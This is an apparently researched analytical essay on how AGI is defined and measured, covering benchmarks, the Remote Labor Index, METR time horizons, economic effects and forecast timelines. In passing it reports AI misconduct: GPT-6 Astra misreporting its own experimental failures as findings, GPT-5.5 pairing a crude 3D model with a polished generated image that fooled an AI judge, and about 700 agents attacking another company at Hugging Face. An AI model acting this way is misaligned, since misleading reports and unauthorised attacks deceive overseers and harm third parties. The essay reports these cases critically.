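Forrester accuses independent critics of "moving the goalposts", meaning they make the definition of AGI harder to meet whenever AI gets close to meeting it. Its example is Marcus, who helped write the Hendrycks definition and then, in Forrester's account, shifted the debate to the ten tasks.

Marcus and Brundage published their tasks at the end of 2024, about ten months before the Hendrycks definition and well over a year before Astra, so Marcus did not invent a harder test because a model had passed the easier one. But he has endorsed two very different standards, the level of a well-educated adult and something close to that of a prize-winner, and it would be easy to cite whichever one the latest model fails. Forrester's complaint that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence is also fair.

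The usual reply to the charge is that AI can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Winograd schemas, for example, were designed so that a program could not solve them by using statistics about which words appear together. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* explains that such statistics proved far more successful than anyone had anticipated. It was reasonable to stop treating the test as a sign of understanding, because the designers had been wrong about what it took to pass. The OECD adds that a speech recognition system may come within a few percentage points of human performance on a test and still be unable to follow speech in arbitrary settings.

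The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that no ARC-AGI-2 score, even 100%, would show that a system was AGI. It compares using a bad measure of intelligence to measuring happiness by how often a person smiles. Yet it also says that a chart of the GPT models' scores on the benchmark would be mostly flat. A similar post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, treats that low score as a sign of how far away AGI is.

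Up to a point, it is legitimate to count a low score against AI without counting a high one in its favour. Suppose 99% of AGIs would pass a test, and so would half of the systems that are not AGI. A failure then makes the odds of AGI 50 times lower, while a pass only roughly doubles them. But a pass is still some evidence for AGI. If flat scores were evidence that AGI was far away, rising scores must weaken that case, and Metaculus's forecasters now expect the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 to be about 96.5%.

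Huxiu argues on different grounds that AGI has not arrived, saying that people would stop disagreeing about it if it had. It lists four rival definitions: OpenAI's is based on economic value, ARC Prize's on efficient learning, Google DeepMind's on a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic's on faster scientific research. But having four definitions is itself a reason to expect disagreement. If Astra met three of them, supporters of the fourth could still deny that it was AGI, without anyone being mistaken about what it could do.

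Critics can avoid moving the goalposts by saying in advance what a result would mean, as ARC Prize did, but developers can still choose how to present the results. Doctoral researchers at Stanford accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. Live Science reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published version gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results suggest that the two figures came from different effort settings, since Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. Astra's best score with the adapter was less than two points above its average across the six settings, but 37 points above its best standard score.

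A more serious concern is that a gain on one benchmark may not appear on others. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness, but Live Science reports that both models scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Forecasters would therefore have seen either a large advance in September or none, depending on which of the two benchmarks they used to define AGI.

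## What happens when AI systems are given whole pieces of work

People who think human-level AI is already cheap tend to treat a job as a set of tasks, while their critics think a job involves more than that. Researchers can test who is right by giving an AI system a whole project of the kind people pay for and judging whether a client would accept the result.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI systems 240 whole projects. They bought most of these from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, including the brief, the input files and the work the freelancer had delivered. One project is a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the means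 to 28.9 hours and $633.

Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would reject it, accept it as meeting the brief equally well, or find it better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that get either of the two higher ratings, with no partial credit for the rest. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

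They report that judges agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but this is a poor measure of how well they agree on borderline cases. When nearly every project fails, two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would still agree about 95% of the time.

The best agent at the launch in October 2025 automated 2.5% of the projects, or six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later models' results, all reached within eight months of the launch. Claude Opus 4.6 automated 4.2%, GPT-5.5 6.3%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%, or 38 projects. With only 240 projects, chance could move Fable 5's rate by nearly five points either way, which is far too little to explain the rise from 2.5%.

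Some of the improvement probably came from the harness, which gave the three newest models a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so 15.8% probably understates what the best agents could do by late 2026.

The index also has biases in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to people, which would have been harder for AI. But they left out back-end programming too, one of AI's strengths, because it did not suit their system for viewing the work. Much of what remains is design, animation and 3D modelling. A low score on such projects is weak evidence about whether AI could do an accountant's work, which is mostly text and numbers.

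The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can finish a commission, which is more than a task but less than a job, so a high score would not show that AI could replace whole occupations either. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes this objection to both the index and GDPval, because their tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

### What a low acceptance rate does to the price

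Mazeika and colleagues also measure how much AI could save a buyer. Their "autoflation" figure is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if the buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each one. To save that much, the buyer would have to know in advance which projects AI can do.

Suppose a buyer has 100 projects that would cost $600 each from freelancers, and an AI system that costs $100 per attempt can do 16 of them. If the buyer knew which 16, using the AI for those would save $8,000 of the $60,000 total. But without knowing, the buyer would have to try the AI on every project, spending $10,000 to avoid $9,600 in freelancer fees and losing $400 before paying anyone to check the results. These prices are realistic, since the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project.

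Checking is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate matched that of human judges on older models. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude, misshapen 3D model of a redesigned bathroom alongside an attractive picture from an image generator. Catching the problem required opening the 3D model in the right software, which agents still did poorly. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress more cheaply than people can. But it could not replace the human checking that makes up most of the cost per accepted task in much office work.

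### Partial credit in tests of office work

AI systems score much higher on other tests. The table shows results from 2026 on three of them. The figures come from Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, and Business Standard.

| Model | Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks in real software) | AutomationBench (business workflows) | OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) |
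|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.6% | 18.1% | 65.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% | 41.4% | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 31.4% | 72.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 51.4% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 53.9% | – |

The scores are rising quickly, but a model that scores 59.3% may have finished fewer than 59.3% of the tasks, because scores can include partial credit. If each of 100 tasks has ten requirements and a model meets six on each, it scores 60% with partial credit and zero if only finished tasks count.

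OpenAI used the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2, though Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts the new model's cost at less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's. The press reports of AutomationBench and OSWorld 2.0 scores do not state whether a half-finished workflow earns partial credit, so those percentages may not be shares of completed work.

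Stricter scoring rules give a better idea of whether a firm could rely on a model. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a test of financial analysis correctly in all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would have to be right about 91% of the time on a single attempt to get that result. IBTimes UK reports that another test, made up of legal assignments, gives a mark of zero for a material factual error, such as an invented citation. A law firm would probably apply a similar rule.

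Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the results against the requirements Epoch AI sets for its employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of these requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece.

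The requirements that the models missed may also be the difficult ones. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other models, set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This is a much worse mistake than a badly formatted table, because it would mislead anyone who trusted the report.

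But the 65% leaves out at least one success. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates its chart-making. If the group keeps removing tasks that AI has learned to do, the average score will understate progress. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a newer test in which none of the six models met the employee standard.

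Mollick takes a more favourable view. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this definition. He asked it to start a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues.

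This is much closer to pursuing a goal than to completing a task on a list. But Mollick was writing at the model's launch, so he could not know whether the business would earn anything. He also accepts that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

### How METR measures long tasks

METR's time horizons are the usual evidence that AI can handle increasingly long work. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

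chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because success falls gradually as tasks get longer. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the first figure were exactly 16 hours, *b* would be about 0.85, and the curve would give horizons of about 71 minutes at 90% success and only four minutes at 99%. The last figure is an extrapolation, but it shows that a model with a long 50% horizon can still be too unreliable, even on short tasks, for somebody who needs work to be right almost every time.

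METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 50% time horizons of 3 hours and 34 minutes for GPT-5 and 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so Opus 4.5's horizon was probably between about 4.3 and 5.3 hours. Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours, the highest value within the range that METR's tasks can measure.

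METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate a 50% horizon, it needs tasks long enough for the model to fail often. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond them. METR also said its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. The horizon may still be growing as fast as before, but METR can no longer measure that with these tasks.

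It is also unclear how far the horizons apply outside software. Opus 4.6 completed 4.2% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, so someone who carelessly applied the model's 12-hour horizon to these projects would have expected it to complete about half of them.

The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the index did not fall as projects got longer, and may have risen slightly. Current models can do some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. This is a problem for both METR and the critics. If AI failed at whole projects mainly because errors pile up over time, it should do better at short ones. The results suggest agents more often fail because they lack a particular skill, such as judging how something looks or using specialised software.

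### Agents on long research projects

Research is a harder test of judgement, because nobody knows the answer beforehand. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

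Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them less open to a different approach. The difference in quality between the engineering and the conclusions is still informative, and it resembles Epoch AI's experience with GPT-6 Astra, which could run an experiment but misread its result.

OpenAI has more experience with long tasks because its researchers use agents every day. In September it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. That figure excludes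 failed tasks, so agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks unaided.

An agent that needs some human help would not meet a definition requiring unaided machines, but it could still save a great deal of labour. If a researcher spends 20 minutes correcting an agent during a six-hour task, one person might supervise many agents. But if the researcher has to watch throughout to know when to step in, the agent saves almost no labour. The share of tasks that needed help does not distinguish between these cases.

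Developers may also want their models to stop for approval. Goldstuck notes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra "waits for your input" when it reaches a consequential decision. Such a pause is better evidence of what OpenAI permits than of what the model could do alone.

### Use, profits and jobs

If AI could do the same work as people for less money, firms that used it should be benefiting greatly and hiring fewer people. The 2019 argument that employers already have plenty of cheap human minds does not resolve this puzzle, because a machine that costs less than those workers would still be worth buying.

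Firms are using more AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that the share of US firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profits from AI may still have grown, because a company that gained ten times as much as the year before would count only once.

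AI should have affected software more than any other field by now. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). At the upper end, developers did about twice as much coding per release.

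Developers may have used some of this extra activity to improve quality, which a count of releases would not show. The lack of extra downloads makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, though users have limited time and may not want more software, however good it is.

An effect on employment appears mainly among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap may mean that employers stop hiring beginners before they lay anyone off. Beginners often do clearly specified tasks that someone else checks, and AI does this kind of work best. But something else could have hurt the same occupations, and the gap alone does not show that AI took over the work.

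### The case that adoption is slow

One explanation is that AI is already good enough for much more work than firms give it. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AGI is not a milestone, and Narayanan continued the argument in a talk to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He said that factors other than capability affect whether people can use AI in the real world.

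This would fit McKinsey's figures, because a firm usually has to buy a system, reorganise its work and retrain its staff before it earns anything from the change. It also matters for forecasts, because the expert surveys are about feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could arrive years before it had much effect on employment.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the use of generative AI at nearly 53% of the population within three years of its public launch, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. Asking a chatbot for help takes minutes, but a bank that wants an agent to approve loans may have to change its software and satisfy its regulator.

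Slow adoption explains the software results less well. The developers whose coding activity rose had already adopted AI, and their output still lagged far behind their activity. Slow adoption doesn't explain the Remote Labor Index results at all. The researchers gave the agents the work, the software and the time, and people rejected most of what the agents produced.

### The case that AI cannot yet do whole jobs

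A second explanation for why firms still hire people is that AI does not yet match them. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason AI's economic effect has been small. Output that meets 65% of the requirements can be useful, but a person must still find and correct the mistakes. When a model reaches 100% on a task, people hand the task over to it, as Epoch AI did with its simple charts.

The gradual progress that Mertens and colleagues found could then cause sudden changes in how much employers use AI. Suppose an employer hands over a task only when the model's work needs no correction, and the model meets 70% of the requirements one year, 85% the next and 100% the year after. The employer needs the same number of people for that task in the first two years and none in the third.

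The Remote Labor Index supports this explanation most directly, but the share of its projects that AI can complete acceptably is rising quickly, so the present gap may not be permanent. The explanation is weaker for the many firms that can use AI without handing over a whole job. If one person with an agent can do the work of two, the firm can hire fewer people even if the agent would fail at every project by itself. The explanation therefore works only if checking and correcting the AI's output also takes up much of the time that AI saves.

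### The case that coordination is the bottleneck

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *Organizing Intelligence* that comparing one AI with one person is the wrong test, because organisations do most of the work in an economy. Their model divides ability into competence (skill at particular tasks) and coordination (how well workers combine their efforts).

In Imas and colleagues' main example, work requires coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores in the two skills, which is low if either skill is weak. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills and so has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would be more competent than any of these workers alone but less competent than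 the team. Imas and colleagues call the team's advantage "mosaic intelligence". Copies of the same AI don't have it, because they share the same weaknesses.

Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. In the example, output per worker is

*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

where *L* is competence, *m* is the number of workers and *c* is their average coordination. The middle term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which soon level off. The last term is the cost of keeping more people informed and working towards the same goal. When *c* is below 1, output per worker peaks at a size of

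1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

The best firm size is six at a coordination score of 0.75, which is the specialists' score. It rises to between 16 and 17 at 0.9, and to 174 at 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, because each worker always produces more in a larger firm. Greater competence raises output at every size but does not change the best size.

In the model, AI that is superhuman at every task but coordinates poorly works best in firms of about seven copies, while AI with modest skills that passes the coordination threshold can take over a large market through one giant firm. The change can be sudden, because firms that rely on people lose their whole market once a firm made only of AI becomes cheaper.

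Wages can fall well before this happens. When AI roughly as good as an average person first enters the example economy, every human worker keeps a job, but specialists' wages fall by 30% and coordinators' by 46%. Their wages fall because firms can copy AI for the cost of the computing, which lowers the price of what these workers produce. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets.

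Imas and colleagues call these scenarios, not forecasts, and admit that the example's formula is somewhat ad hoc. Nobody has measured a real AI system's coordination score on their scale, so the threshold of 1 cannot yet be used to predict a date.

Their evidence that agents coordinate badly is mixed. They cite earlier research in which teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, and in which adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Much of this research dates from 2025, before the current models. Hindustan Times reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 has since directed more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working operating system. The demonstration was Anthropic's own and began with an empty folder, so the agents did not have to work within an existing business.

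The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. Imas and colleagues treat it as a breakdown, because about 700 agents shared false beliefs and attacked another company instead of doing their assigned tasks. But the agents had to coordinate well to organise such an attack. This suggests that agents may learn to work together before anyone can rely on them to pursue the right goal.

Coordination cannot be the only bottleneck. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that a single professional can complete and that don't require dealing with people, yet AI systems failed at least 84% of them. Poor coordination may explain why good agents do not make a good firm, but these agents fell short of the professionals' standard even when working alone.

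### Data that could separate the explanations

All three explanations can be partly true. Each is consistent with small profits and little overall job loss, but their other predictions differ.

| Explanation | If AI stopped improving today | Where the effects should appear first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption is slow | The effects would keep growing for years | New firms and clients with little to reorganise | Firms that have fully reorganised gain little more than others |
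| AI cannot yet do whole jobs | The effects would soon level off | Work where people accept most of what agents produce unaided | Agents can do whole jobs, but employers in a position to use them do not |
| Coordination is the bottleneck | Individuals would gain more than organisations | Wages, then the size of firms | Teams of agents coordinate well, but human firms keep their advantage |

Freelance work is a good test of the first explanation, because a client who wants a logo can quickly try an AI system instead of hiring a designer. If adoption were the main obstacle, demand should fall quickly for projects that agents already complete well. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. That counts against a simple collapse in freelance work, but these projects may be larger for other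 reasons, and both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates work.

A better test would compare acceptance rates with changes in demand for each category of work. If clients accepted AI's work on half of all data-analysis projects and almost no animation projects, the second explanation would predict a much larger fall in demand for data analysts than for animators. Similar falls in both would suggest some other cause.

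Researchers could test how much coordination matters by giving one agent and a team of agents the same projects and total budget. If the team did much better as its members improved at working together, while the single agent's results barely changed, coordination would be the more important limit. A 19% employment gap among young workers counts against the prediction about wages unless their pay fell first. Researchers could use payroll records to check whether it did, by comparing the pay of new recruits in exposed jobs before and after the gap opened.

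## When human-level AI is expected under each definition

Forecasts for human-level AI, or something close to it, range from 2027 to 2116. Researchers in a single survey gave both 2047 and 2116, depending on the wording of the question. Much of the spread therefore comes from differences in the questions, though some of it reflects disagreement about how fast AI is improving.

The earliest dates come mostly from people who build AI or study it full-time. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that in November his colleague Shane Legg raised his estimated chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Daniel Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder at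 mid-2028.

The same group has since forecast two harder milestones, defined in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

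| What has to exist | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Even odds by, unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | Late 2026 | September 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 2027, if nobody slows development |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, on the same condition |
| Minimal AGI | Legg | November 2026 | 65% chance by 2028 |
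| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| AGI | Hassabis | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 (his estimate) |
| First general AI system | Metaculus | Late 2026 | November 2030 |
| HLMI | AI researchers | Survey published September 2026 | 2042 |
| HLMI | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
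| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without that assumption, the chances fall to about 20%, 40% and 60%, and the date with even odds moves to the late 2050s. These adjusted figures are approximate because they combine median answers to separate questions.

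The AI Futures Project's dates are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development, which may not hold. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown and that several rivals have supported him. If they do slow down, human-level AI could arrive later than the group expects, even if the group is right about the technology.

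### Why one survey gave dates 69 years apart

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of the researchers invited. All had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent a version of the question about either every task (HLMI) or every occupation (full automation of labour).

Within each version, some respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, while others gave the chance for particular years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The 2047 figure is therefore the year in which the average chance of HLMI reaches 50%, which may not be the typical respondent's best guess.

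| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The organisers assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views about AI, and the gap must come almost entirely from the questions. Respondents may have been confused about physical work and adoption, but the two versions also differed in other ways.

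Only the HLMI version included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. In the occupations version, respondents first answered questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about such a job first may well lead people to give a later date for automating all occupations.

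The 2116 figure is also less reliable than the 2047 one. Respondents who gave probabilities for particular years did so only for the next few decades, so their contribution to a date 93 years away depends on how the fitted curve extends beyond those years.

This makes small differences between surveys hard to interpret, though it doesn't show which version is closer to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050, only three years later than the 2047 researchers gave for HLMI, but asking those researchers in a different way moved their date by 69 years.

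### Forecasts of different things

Even if everyone expected the same rate of progress, the dates in the table would differ somewhat because the definitions differ. For example, in December 2025 Legg expected minimal AGI in about two years and full AGI three to six years after that, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. His forecasts therefore ranged from about 2028 to 2034, depending on the definition.

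In March 2024 Legg said that AGI might be achieved soon, but that deploying it was "decades away", partly because AI had to become cheaper and robotics had to mature (ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024)). On this view, human-level AI could arrive decades before it becomes as cheap as human labour. A gap of decades seems too long for office work, given how quickly the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen since. It is more plausible for physical work, which needs robots as well as computing.

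The date also depends on the quality of work required. Mertens and colleagues project that, if recent trends continue, leading models will complete most text-based tasks with 88–97% success by 2030, counting work as successful if it is minimally sufficient. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts forecast human-level AI 20 years later, but they were using a far higher standard, so the two forecasts could both be right.

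### Different views of the same thing

Different definitions cannot explain the whole spread in forecasts. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the best people in each field, a higher standard than the institute's 90th percentile, yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The institute's experts gave their AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. That AGI also has to be for sale at a limited price, and a majority of the institute's panel has to agree that it exists. Those requirements might add a few years, but probably not decades.

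The two groups also answered six months apart, and new evidence appeared in between. Eli Lifland moved his date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 because of that evidence, which suggests that the new evidence explains only a small part of the gap between the groups.

Hassabis and Gary Marcus share a definition of AGI but disagree about when it will arrive. In January 2026 Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, including the ability to produce a theory like Einstein's general relativity. He added physical skills to the definition and said AGI was five to ten years away. A few months later he said it would arrive in about 2030, give or take a year. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) accepted the January definition and wrote that AGI would not arrive this decade.

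They agree about some of what is missing. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis still considers continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning unsolved. They disagree mostly about how long such problems will take to solve, and neither has published a calculation that would settle it.

Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027 has met similar doubts. The company uses the term for a system cleverer than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated the prediction in a testable form and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. That estimate came before the evidence that shortened many forecasts in November 2026, so the author might give a higher figure now.

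Two forecasts of the same milestone can also look further apart than they are. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If one forecaster's estimate were 55% and another's 45%, they would give opposite answers to "Will it happen in 2027?" despite differing by only ten percentage points.

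### How researchers' dates have moved

AI Impacts asked almost identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the changes between its surveys are more informative than any single date. The even-odds date for HLMI moved only one year earlier between the first two surveys, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the release of ChatGPT between them probably explains much of that change. It moved another five years earlier in the survey published in September 2026.

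An older survey suggests the shift is bigger than these dates imply. Müller and Bostrom received 170 replies in 2012 and 2013, a response rate of 31%. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would match a typical human at most professions by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. A decade later, AI Impacts' respondents gave a similar date for HLMI, which is much harder to reach. The groups were different, but researchers seem to expect considerably faster progress than they did then.

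Some individual forecasters have moved faster. In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI could still be five to ten years away, and ten months later he thought it was two to three years away. Legg, however, has kept the same date for more than a decade. In 2011 he first gave even odds for 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023). In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that forecast and called claims that AGI had already arrived premature (CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* (2026)).

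By keeping 2028 as his date for a 50% chance of AGI, Legg became much more confident that it was near. Spread evenly, a 50% chance over the 17 years from 2011 to 2028 is about 4% a year, while the same chance over two years is about 29% a year.

### Why the AI Futures Project moved its dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. By the time it was published in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for this had moved to 2028, and other authors expected it later (Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*). In December, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research beforehand. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved up his date for an automated coder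 from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described a simple method for forecasting an automated coder. It uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

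Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Starting from 1.04, which he considered a rough lower bound for present uplift, the same growth takes about 44 months and gives April 2030. The date therefore depends heavily on present uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

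Kokotajlo got much the same date from two other methods, based on revenue and METR's time horizons, and took this as a reason to be more confident. Less than three months later, the group announced that its model had been badly wrong.

The cause was a report by METR, which had spent 11 weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic. According to the Indian Express, its main result was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the forecasting model's most aggressive settings had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

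The group then tried several new methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on the same report, and three methods had also given dates close to each other in August.

Outsiders cannot properly check the report either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

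### How much a faster pace changes the date

Faster progress alone does not imply that AGI will arrive in 2027. Suppose the Forecasting Research Institute's experts assumed the old pace when they put AGI 24 years away. If progress became 1.7 times as fast and stayed at that pace, the wait would fall to about 14 years and AGI would arrive in 2040. To forecast 2027, a forecaster would also have to believe either that little work remains or that progress will keep speeding up.

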